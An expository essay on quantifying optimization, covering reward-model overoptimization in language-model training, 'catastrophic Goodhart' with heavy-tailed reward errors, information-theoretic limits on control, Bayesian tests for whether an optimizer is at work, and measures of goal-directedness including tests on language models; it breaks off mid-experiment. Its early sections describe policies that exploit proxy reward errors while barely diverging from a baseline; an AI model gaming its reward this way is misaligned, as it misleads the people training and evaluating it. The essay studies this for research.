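Developers often train a language model to produce answers that people prefer. They collect comparisons between pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Alternatively, they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write N answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.

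Either way, the original model is a natural baseline, and the KL divergence from it measures how far the optimization has moved the answers. Developers limit or penalize this divergence because a reward model is only a proxy for what people want. A language model that moves too far from the baseline may produce answers that score well but aren't good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how divergence affects quality. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these pairs. They then optimized against the proxies, both by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts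 the language model itself.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

- Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases, the gold reward rises and then falls while the proxy's score keeps rising. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 4 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats.

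Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then tested it on up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning curve can't be right near d = 0 because its slope is infinite there.

Part of the shortfall between proxy and gold reward comes from selecting for errors. If the true quality of answers and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, the gain in proxy score splits between them in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of any gain is in true quality. Under these assumptions, selecting for errors would only slow the rise in gold reward, so the later fall must have another cause, such as errors that don't fit the assumptions.

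KL divergence worked well for comparing runs of the same method but badly for comparing different methods. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at nearly the same divergence, but reinforcement learning diverged far more from the baseline than best-of-N for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A language model can move a long way from its baseline by changing features that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the proxy's score.

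They also penalized divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty didn't improve the gold reward at any given divergence, so it had much the same effect as stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

### When a small divergence is not safe

A limit on divergence does limit the gain in reward if rewards follow a bell curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof. Let Q be the baseline distribution, P the optimized one and K their divergence D(P ‖ Q) in nats. For any function f,

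E_P[f] ≤ K + ln E_Q[eᶠ].

Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward, μ is its average under the baseline and t is any positive number. If the baseline rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, so the gain can't exceed

σ√(2K).

At the 5.93 nats of best-of-1,024, the largest possible gain is 3.44 standard deviations. The best of 1,024 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-N comes close to that limit.

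The ceiling disappears if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the average reward can then rise by any amount while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the reward contains an error that exceeds any number t above 1 with probability 1/t². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion answers. If a language model makes them occur once in 10,000 answers, its average reward rises by about 200, but its divergence from the baseline is only about 0.0025 bits. The true quality of the answers hardly changes, because 9,999 in 10,000 are no different from before. If the error instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise in average reward would take a divergence of at least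 29,000 bits.

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. But they also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty on divergence lets true quality rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open-source reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. They also searched for unusual strings with very high scores. A language model that used the best of these in 1 percent of its answers would diverge from its baseline by 13.35 nats, or about 19 bits, but would raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

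The theorem shows that harmful low-divergence strategies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them, and a reward with an upper limit rules out such strategies. However, the reassuring result assumes independence, which probably fails for real reward models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty on divergence can't by itself explain why this kind of training has worked so far.

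Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the results depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues supply one for an idealized case, in which answers have independent bell-curve rewards and each prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. A developer therefore gains nothing by letting the divergence grow far beyond the logarithm of pM. Additional data quickly become less valuable, because doubling the limit imposed by the data requires raising 2pM to roughly its fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

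The researchers tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the highest gold reward, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and it did slightly better than √(log M) when the preference labels were noisy. The experiment supports logarithmic growth more strongly than it supports the square root, though the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies with noiseless labels.

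Their model also doesn't explain why gold reward eventually falls. Its ideal proxy makes the best possible use of the data, so gold reward at worst levels off as optimization increases.

### What a controller gains by looking

Best-of-N selection needs information about the options, because someone who can't tell them apart can't pick the best. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a general limit on how far information can help control a system. They distinguish blind control, which ignores the system's state (a hand brake, for example), from feedback control, which measures it first.

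Let X be the system's state before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards and C the controller's state, which may depend on a measurement of X. Their mutual information is

I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C),

where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X | C) is the average entropy that remains once someone knows C. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C),

where B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind action can achieve, starting from any distribution over the system's states. Each bit that the controller learns is therefore worth at most one bit of entropy beyond B.

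In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that is either 0 or 1. The controller can leave it alone or flip it. If the two states are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, and a blind controller can't reduce it because the states remain equally likely whether or not it flips the system. A controller that observes the state can leave a 0 alone and flip a 1, so the system always ends at 0. This controller gains 1 bit of information and reduces the entropy by 1 bit.

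Now suppose the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time. The system ends at 1 in 10 percent of cases, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. Entropy has fallen by 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the sensor and the system. If the system instead starts at 1 only a quarter of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.41 bits, but entropy falls by only 0.34 bits. The theorem gives a maximum reduction, and a controller can fall short of it by not using all the information the sensor supplies.

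Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* proves the theorem by treating a controller with a sensor as a collection of blind controllers, one for each reading. After a reading c, the system has entropy H(X | c), and the action that follows can lower this by at most B. The remaining entropy, averaged over the readings, is therefore at least H(X | C) − B. The final state X′ is at least as uncertain when the reading is unknown, so H(X′) ≥ H(X | C) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

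Blind actions can be useless or even harmful. In a chaotic system, every available action may double the range of positions the system could be in, which adds 1 bit of entropy per step. The sensor must then supply at least 1 bit per step just to keep the uncertainty from growing. In other systems, a blind action can remove all the uncertainty. If the controller of the 0-or-1 system could press a reset button that always produces 0, it would not need a sensor.

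*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, applies it in reverse to infer something about a controller's inner state from what it does. If a controller lowers a system's entropy by 5 bits when B is 2, it must have at least 3 bits of information about the system's initial state.

A fall in entropy doesn't show that the controller has achieved anything good. Touchette and Lloyd say that limiting entropy is necessary for control but only part of it. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general convex cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

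### How much one observed bit can unlock

John Wentworth conjectured that observing n additional bits lets a system perform at most n additional bits of optimization. The theorem seems to have already answered this question.

His definition of optimization differs from Touchette and Lloyd's. He gives the system a random goal and lets it act on the world. He then measures optimization as the number of bits an observer can learn about the goal from the outcome alone, assuming the system uses the best possible strategy. A system that can steer the world to whichever of eight outcomes its goal requires therefore performs 3 bits of optimization.

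The conjecture holds for the system that is either 0 or 1. A blind controller can't influence the final state, so the outcome contains no information about its goal. A controller that observes the system's state can produce either final state on demand, so observing 1 bit adds 1 bit of information about the goal to the outcome.

An optimizer can gain more bits of optimization than the bits of information it observes. In Wentworth's counterexample, a random 50-bit password protects a channel for million-bit messages. A sender who knows the password can send any message, which is about a million bits of optimization. A sender who doesn't know it guesses correctly once in 2⁵⁰ tries, and so achieves about a billionth of a bit on average. Observing the 50-bit password therefore adds almost a million bits of optimization.

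Even a single bit of information can produce a large gain. Suppose a lock has a one-digit key, 0 or 1, and delivers a 1,000-bit message if the key is right and zeros otherwise. A sender who has to guess the key gets about 500 bits through on average, while one who has seen it gets all 1,000 through. The gain from that one bit grows without limit as the message gets longer.

dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, therefore gives the answer as "arbitrarily many", and points out that real locks work like this. Someone who knows a bank password can have an effect out of all proportion to its length, because banks have set up the world to respond to it.

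Wentworth next asked how fast the gain can grow compared with what the system could do without observations. Each observed bit at most roughly doubles the result in the lock examples, but this can't hold in general, because the controller of the 0-or-1 system goes from 0 bits to 1, and doubling zero gives zero.

The lock is consistent with the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, despite seeming to conflict with it, even if we measure it by entropy. Suppose the correct key erases a memory of 1,000 random bits. The initial entropy is 1,001 bits, including one for the unknown key. A controller that has seen the key always erases the memory, so the entropy falls by 1,000 bits. A blind controller succeeds half of the time, so the entropy falls by 500 bits. Observing one bit therefore lowers the entropy by 500 bits more than the best blind control from the same starting point.

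The theorem allows this because B covers every possible starting distribution, including one in which the key is always 0. From that distribution, a blind controller that always enters 0 erases all 1,000 bits. B is therefore 1,000, and the theorem's limit for a controller that sees the key is 1,001. In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd warn against misreading the theorem as a comparison with blind control from the actual starting distribution.

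Erasing a memory destroys information, which the fundamental laws of physics don't allow. So dr s considers a string of bits that represents an entire world with reversible laws. Such laws only rearrange the possible states, so blind action can't lower the total entropy (B is zero). Each observed bit can lower the total by at most 1 bit.

A lock can still exist in this world, but it has to swap bits instead of overwriting them. When the key matches, the prepared message moves into the target and the target's old contents move to where the message was. The simplest lock of this kind also uses up two "fuel" bits, one known to be 0 and the other 1. Opening the lock can move any amount of order to where the controller wants it, but that order must already exist somewhere else.

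### Influence at a distance

Optimizers often act on things far away or far in the future, through a chain of causes. Wentworth proved that the number of bits of optimization, measured by KL divergence, cannot increase along such a chain.

Suppose an optimizer's output A influences M₁, which influences M₂, and so on. We compare two cases, one with the actual optimizer and one with a baseline distribution over A. Everything after A works the same way in both. If P is the actual distribution and Q the baseline, then

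D(P(M₂) ‖ Q(M₂)) ≤ D(P(M₁) ‖ Q(M₁)) ≤ D(P(A) ‖ Q(A)).

The proof splits the joint divergence of A and M₁ in two ways. It equals the divergence of A plus the average divergence of M₁ given A. The second term is zero because M₁ depends on A in the same way in both cases. The joint divergence also equals the divergence of M₁ plus the average divergence of A given M₁, and this last term can't be negative. The divergence of M₁ is therefore no larger than that of A, and the same argument applies to each later link.

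Suppose an optimizer always sends a 1, while the baseline sends 0 or 1 with equal probability. The divergence is 1 bit. If the message passes through relays that each flip it 10 percent of the time, the divergence falls to 0.53 bits after one relay, 0.32 after two and 0.20 after three.

The result also limits what someone can make happen. One reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs per second, so a player can enter 36 million bits in an hour. If the player can make some event certain in that hour, random inputs would cause it with a probability of at least 1 in 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

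Another reader objected that a game without a player receives no inputs, rather than random ones. With that baseline, any sequence that contains an input has probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the theorem sets no limit.

A small number of bits can also have enormous consequences, because the measure reflects how precisely someone selects an outcome, not how much that outcome changes. One commenter described sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then transforms the world. If the code is a thousand characters long, at 8 bits each, it represents at most 8,000 bits of optimization relative to random typing. Wentworth agreed that this is a small amount, but replied that it doesn't let the sender choose the superintelligence's goal. Specifying a particular goal would take more bits.

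The theorem also assumes that the output isn't based on an observation of something that affects the later links. The controller that looks at the 0-or-1 system and flips it if it is 1 breaks this assumption. It flips the system half of the time, just like a controller that acts at random, so the divergence of its actions is 0 bits. Yet the system always ends at 0, which is a divergence of 1 bit. The divergence seems to increase along the chain because the controller's flips match the system's initial state.

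We can correct for this by treating the action and the observed state together as the first link. Their joint divergence is the divergence of the action plus the mutual information between action and state. In this example, the total is 0 + 1 = 1 bit.

The lock with a one-digit key shows how this fits with the answer "arbitrarily many". Take random entries as the baseline, and suppose a sender wants to deliver one particular 1,000-bit message. A blind sender always enters the same key and message, a divergence of 1,001 bits, but the key is wrong half the time, so only about 500 bits reach the outcome. A sender who has seen the key contributes 1,000 bits through the message and 1 bit of mutual information, and all 1,001 reach the outcome. The observed bit increases the optimization of the outcome by about 500 bits because it stops the lock from blocking the message the sender was already entering.

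## When an outcome is evidence that an optimizer is at work

Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimizers rests on Bayes' rule. In *Measuring Optimization Power* he writes that his score "plugs directly into Bayesian updating". But Bayes' rule compares two explanations:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | optimizer) / P(evidence | no optimizer).

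The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky's score gives information only about the denominator, the probability of the outcome under chance. An outcome that is improbable under chance is not evidence for an optimizer if it is even less probable with an optimizer at work.

### Tail probabilities and likelihood ratios

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared his argument to a common mistake with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work. Bits of optimization are the logarithm of a similar probability, called a tail probability, which also counts all the better outcomes that didn't happen. The commenter wanted to use the probability of the actual outcome under each hypothesis instead.

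Suppose we know that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, and we observe a 10-bit outcome. An outcome at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries, but an optimizer would always do better, so the outcome is evidence that no optimizer is present.

In the example with eight equally likely states, the score can overstate or understate the evidence for an optimizer. If the suspected optimizer always produces X7, seeing X6 rules it out, even though X6 scores 2 bits. If the suspected optimizer always produces X6, seeing X6 favours it by 1 ÷ 1/8, or 8 to 1, which is stronger evidence than the 4 to 1 that corresponds to 2 bits.

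The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's argument might work if an optimizer were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. For a continuous outcome space, chance gives a score of b bits a probability density of (ln 2)2⁻ᵇ. No distribution can spread evenly over all positive numbers, so suppose that the optimizer's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 bits, a density of 1/100. The likelihood ratio is then

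2ᵇ / (100 ln 2) ≈ 2ᵇ / 69.

A 10-bit outcome favours the optimizer by about 15 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and a 20-bit outcome favours it by about 15,000 to 1. Any outcome below about 6.1 bits is evidence against an optimizer. Under this assumption Yudkowsky is right about very high scores, since the ratio still doubles with each extra bit, but roughly the first six bits provide no net evidence for an optimizer.

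### Estimating how many options it tried

A reply to Armstrong's 2012 criticism of the measure suggested supplying the missing term in the ratio by modeling the optimizer as best-of-N selection and asking how well each value of N explains the outcome. N = 1 means no selection.

Suppose v is the outcome's rank under the baseline, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The best of N draws has density N vᴺ⁻¹ at that rank, the same density used to calculate its KL divergence. A single draw has density 1, so N vᴺ⁻¹ is the likelihood ratio between the best of N draws and a single draw. For an outcome at the edge of the top 1/1,024, v is 1,023/1,024.

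| Number of draws (N) | Likelihood ratio against a single draw |
|---|---|
| 32 | 31 |
| 1,024 | 377 |
| 4,096 | 75 |
| 16,384 | 0.0018 |

The best fit is very close to N = 1,024, and even that value is favoured by only about 377 to 1. The ratio is lower than 1,024 to 1 because the best of 1,024 draws often lands above or below the top 1/1,024 point. Beyond about 9,360 draws, the outcome is evidence against selection, because that many draws should have found something better. The calculation reproduces the commenter's objection without a special rule.

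Suppose we thought the odds of an optimizer were 1 to 1,000 before seeing the outcome. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 377 gives odds of 0.377 to 1, or a probability of about 27 percent. Someone who treated 10 bits as a likelihood ratio of 1,024 would get 51 percent.

The 27 percent figure is too high because it uses the value of N that best fits the outcome. If N was equally likely to be any power of two from 2 to 1,048,576, we have to average the likelihood ratio over those 20 values. The average is about 74 to 1, which lowers the probability of an optimizer to 7 percent. One outcome also does little to narrow down N, since every value from about 40 to 5,000 makes the outcome at least a tenth as likely as the best value does.

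The formula needs a small change when there are only a few possible outcomes. With eight states, the best of N draws is X6 with probability (7/8)ᴺ − (6/8)ᴺ. This probability is largest at N = 5, where observing X6 favours selection over a single draw by 2.2 to 1. For X7, the best possible result, the ratio keeps growing with N but never exceeds 8 to 1, so observing X7 can't distinguish a strong optimizer from an even stronger one.

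### The cost of naming a goal

So far the observer has known what the optimizer wants. Yudkowsky raises a harder case, in which someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails, but a mind may have wanted exactly that string.

A given string of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of 2⁻³⁰ under chance. A mind that wanted that string and could control the coin would produce it with certainty, so this hypothesis explains the result better by 30 bits. But there are 2³⁰ strings the mind could have wanted, and specifying the right one takes 30 bits. If all these goals are equally likely, the probability of the string under "a mind with some unknown goal" is 2⁻³⁰ × 1, the same as under chance. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the flips are no evidence of a mind.

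If the next 30 flips give the same string, the hypothesis gains another 30 bits of evidence, but the goal still has to be specified only once.

This accounting follows Yudkowsky's message-length test, under which calling something an optimizer is justified only if it shortens the description of events. He compares the test to a business that has to earn back its costs. An observer must use some of the evidence to establish that an optimizer exists, some to identify its goal and some to estimate its power, and only the remainder counts as a net gain.

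Suppose we give the hypothesis that a driver is going to the airport a penalty of 24 bits, with 10 bits for the claim that the driver has a destination at all, 10 for choosing the airport from 1,024 possible destinations, and 4 for choosing one of 16 levels of skill. As calculated earlier, one perfect trip gives 15.8 bits of evidence for this hypothesis over a driver who turns at random, which is less than the penalty. A second perfect trip from another part of the city brings the evidence to 31.7 bits. This exceeds the penalty by 7.7 bits, so the odds are about 200 to 1 in favor of the airport hypothesis over random turns.

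### Mechanical rivals

The hypothesis that an optimizer is at work also has to explain the outcome better than hypotheses that involve neither chance nor goals. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to the rule that it always does.

A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky's account makes the principle of least action infinitely intelligent. This principle of physics says that a moving body takes the path that makes a quantity called the action as small as possible. (Strictly, the action only has to be stationary, so that tiny changes to the path leave it almost unchanged.) The commenter could never find a path with less action than the one the planets take. But Newton's equations predict the same path without mentioning a goal, so describing the planets as wanting something doesn't make the prediction any simpler here either.

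According to Yudkowsky, a goal is a better explanation when we can't predict a system's intermediate steps in detail but can still predict a narrow final result, even after disturbing the system. If roadworks close a street, a driver's usual turns no longer predict the route, but knowing that the driver is going to the airport still lets us predict where the car will end up. Whether a goal is the better explanation depends partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person part by part, as we predict a machine, without needing to mention the person's goals.

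### Specified complexity

One commenter joked that Yudkowsky's argument would please "the ID folks", since a universe highly suited to life would then imply an optimizing agent. Supporters of intelligent design (ID) argue that some features of living things are evidence of a designer. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who is one of the movement's leading figures, had tried to build a formal test that infers design by ruling out chance. The test is based on specified complexity, which an event has if it is very improbable and also fits a pattern that is easy to describe.

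In 2005 Dembski gave the formula

χ = −log₂[10¹²⁰ × φ(T) × P(T | H)].

T is the pattern and P(T | H) is its probability under a chance hypothesis H. φ(T) is the number of patterns that are at least as easy to describe as T, and including it adjusts for choosing the pattern after seeing the event. The factor 10¹²⁰ is Seth Lloyd's estimate of how many elementary operations the observable universe could have performed, and it adjusts for all the opportunities the event had to occur. Dembski infers design if χ is greater than 1.

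The test calculates χ, in bits, by taking the improbability of the pattern and subtracting log₂ φ(T) and about 399. Here φ(T) is the number of patterns as simple as the one observed, and the 399 accounts for the number of opportunities for it to occur. If a coin lands heads 500 times in a row and about 1,000 patterns are as simple as "all heads", χ is 500 − 10 − 399, or about 91. That is a good reason to reject the idea that the coin is fair, but not a good reason to prefer a designer to a jammed machine as the explanation.

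Dembski answers that H must cover all the relevant natural processes, including Darwinian evolution. The whole difficulty is then estimating P(T | H). For the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that some bacteria use to swim, he estimated φ(T) at 10²⁰, so its probability under all those processes would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. He acknowledged that nobody had done the precise calculation. Even a reliable value would provide only half of a likelihood ratio, because the test leaves out how probable the flagellum would be if there were a designer. Dembski defended this omission by arguing that one can eliminate chance without assigning probabilities to what a designer would do.

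In a detailed critique, the biologist Wesley Elsberry and the computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit found that Dembski calculated probabilities in two incompatible ways. He based some on the process that was supposed to have produced the object, and others on the assumption that every possible arrangement was equally likely. With the second method, any process that favours some arrangements over others can appear to create specified complexity, even without a designer. Elsberry and Shallit also objected that his rules for what counts as a legitimate pattern were too vague for two people to apply with the same result. As an alternative to his method, they proposed measuring how far a string can be compressed, and argued that high compressibility points to a simple computational process.

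Dembski later worked with the engineers Winston Ewert and Robert Marks on an algorithmic version, which replaces the count of patterns with Kolmogorov complexity:

ASC(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x | C).

Here x is the observed object, and the program that prints it may use background information C. For 30 random-looking flips, the first term is 30 bits and the second is usually about 30, so the score is around zero. A thousand heads score nearly 1,000 bits, because a short program prints them. Any program that prints x gives an upper limit on K and so a lower limit on the score.

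With this version, if P is the true distribution, the probability of a score of k or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. This is because any x with such a score has P(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ × 2^−K(x | C), and the terms 2^−K(x | C) sum to at most 1 over all x, provided that no program is the beginning of another.

The same algebra shows that the guarantee provides little evidence of a designer. Raising 2 to the power of ASC(x) gives 2^−K(x | C) / P(x), which is a likelihood ratio. The numerator is roughly the probability that a randomly chosen program would output x. A high score therefore favours some computable process over the chance hypothesis P, but that process could be a jammed machine or a growing crystal. Elsberry and Shallit had reached a similar conclusion about compressible strings.

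### Agents and devices

A fair test needs to compare what an optimizer would do with what a mindless mechanism would do. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) built such a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. Dennett distinguished this from predicting a system from its physical workings.

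In the test, a device is a rule that maps what a system has observed and done so far to its next action. An agent is a goal together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. Each hypothesis is a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many devices or many agents. With equal prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

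where each M is the probability that the mixture assigned to the observed actions.

A stone in flight is a device on this account, because Newton's laws predict the curve of its path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the room is cold" is about as long as the goal "keep the room warm". AlphaGo's policy network plays the board game Go well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of numbers, while the goal of winning is easy to state.

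Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it. With 24 such situations and four possible moves, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. The device mixture updates its probabilities as the triangle moves. The first time a situation arises, each move has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle turns left, the probability of turning left in that situation rises to 2/5, and after a second left turn there it rises to 3/6.

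An agent's goal could be to reach any one of four balloons. For each goal, the researchers calculated the best moves from every square, then averaged the probability of the observed moves over all possible error rates. If there is always a single best move and the triangle takes it T times in a row, this average is 1/(T + 1). Twenty-five perfect moves would therefore take log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits to encode, plus 2 bits to name the balloon.

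The table converts their results to bits. A lower cost means that the hypothesis predicted the path better.

| Path of the triangle | Device cost | Agent cost | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device |

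The clumsy route to the blue balloon counts as stronger evidence of an agent (16.6 bits) than the direct route to the magenta one (9.9 bits), because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the longer path gives more opportunities to tell the hypotheses apart.

The test gives a 92 percent probability of a device for the random path. But a model that assigned every move a probability of 1/4 would need exactly 200 bits, fewer than either mixture. Because the test compares only two hypotheses, a high probability for one may just mean that the other fits the path slightly worse.

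The result can also depend heavily on the assumptions made about agents' goals. In one run, the triangle headed toward the magenta balloon but changed course before reaching it and went to the green one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, describing this path takes 132.9 bits under the agent hypothesis and 93.0 under the device hypothesis, which favours a device by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then used a mixture in which agents can change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. This reduced the figure for the agent hypothesis to 43.7 bits, which favours an agent by about 700 trillion to one. Allowing changes is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but such large odds are only as reliable as the assumptions used to calculate them.

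Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, which covers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. A device can contain a general planning program with a goal written into it, so the advantage of the agent hypothesis over the device hypothesis can never be much more than the length of that planning program. Penalizing programs that take a long time to run weakens this limit. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalized for its planning, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, the researchers suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal, which seems somewhat arbitrary.

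### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits per decision on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On this interpretation, 100 such decisions provide about 28 bits.

To find the best model of the mouse, we choose a single number, the rationality parameter β. The model takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the utility of the action's outcome. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. Suppose getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. The real mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A random model averages 0, so we raise β until the model also averages 0.6, which happens at β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

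This also works for long sequences of decisions. Soft value iteration calculates what the model would do at each step, working backwards from the last decision. The slope of predictive accuracy with respect to β is the real system's average utility minus the model's. Since accuracy has only one peak, an algorithm can keep adjusting β in the direction of the slope until the two averages match.

If the system's goal is unknown, the algorithm can also search over possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to assign a utility to each state and adjusted the network together with β. This search can end at a goal that isn't the best one, so its result is only a lower bound on the true score.

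The researchers tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge. On 30 percent of moves, wind pushes it one square too far upward. As the researchers made the agent act at random more often, both scores fell toward zero.

A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to up to four squares along each of two edges. The score for the actual goal fell, because more policies do well on an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is trying. But the score for an unknown goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be pursuing only those squares. The algorithm correctly found strong evidence that the agent had a goal, but identified the wrong one.

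A theorem in the same paper shows that some goals can't be told apart from the steps toward them. If a system affects next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it scores at least as high for a goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. An observer can therefore detect a long-term planner before its plan finishes, but can't always identify the plan's final goal.

Unlike the message-length test, the search over goals doesn't penalize a goal for the length of its description. If the permitted goals include utilities defined on the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, because one of those utilities is highest for exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing goals about other things, such as the states of the world. They add that measuring a language model's goals with respect to the text it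 writes would reveal little for the same reason. They also mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative.

### Kosoy's inference of a goal

Kosoy's method does charge for the goal. She wanted an AI system to be able to work out what its user wants, and her rule builds on her measure that ranks policies by how rarely a random policy does as well. If an agent follows policy π\*, the weight of a possible utility function U is

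2^−K(U) / Pr[E(U | π) ≥ E(U | π\*)],

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U, and π is a policy drawn at random with simpler policies more likely. In bits, the weight is the agent's optimization score for that goal minus the cost of naming it.

Every agent perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what the agent did and 0 to everything else. If the behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, only about one random policy in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ matches it, so the goal gains 1,000 bits. But the goal contains a description of the behaviour, so specifying it also takes about 1,000 bits, and subtracting these leaves a total near zero. The string of 30 flips scores near zero for the same reason. A coin that always lands heads also scores almost nothing, because "always heads" is such a short program that random policies do it quite often.

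The rule assigns a higher probability to the simpler of two goals when the agent's behaviour serves both equally well, and this may be wrong for people. One reader compared a simple goal, such as making human brains feel happy, with a fuller one that counts putting everyone's brain in a vat as a bad way to achieve this. An average person's behaviour might serve the two about equally well, since nobody gets the chance to put everyone in a vat. If the fuller goal takes 100 more bits to describe, the rule makes the simple one 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable.

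As in the universal version of agents and devices, a general planner limits an agent's optimization score. A program that combines a goal with a planner that tries every possibility is only slightly longer than the goal, so the score can't exceed the number of bits needed to specify the goal by much more than the length of the planner. Kosoy's bounded variant penalizes exhaustive planning by also counting the computation it uses. A reader asked how a real computer could use the rule, since nobody can calculate K(U) exactly, and was told that it would have to make increasingly well-informed guesses.

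### Tests on language models

A poor result may mean that a system has no goal, or only that it isn't very able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring how fully a model uses its abilities. Their score is

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

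For instance, random choices might build a 15 cm tower on average, while a model with certain abilities could build one of 17 cm. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, it scores 0.75. A weak model can score 1 by building the tallest tower it can.

The researchers gave eight models tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to measure the blocks' heights with an unreliable instrument, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. In a separate test, the researchers measured how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block. They then used the errors from that test to simulate 10,000 towers and predict how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully during the larger task.

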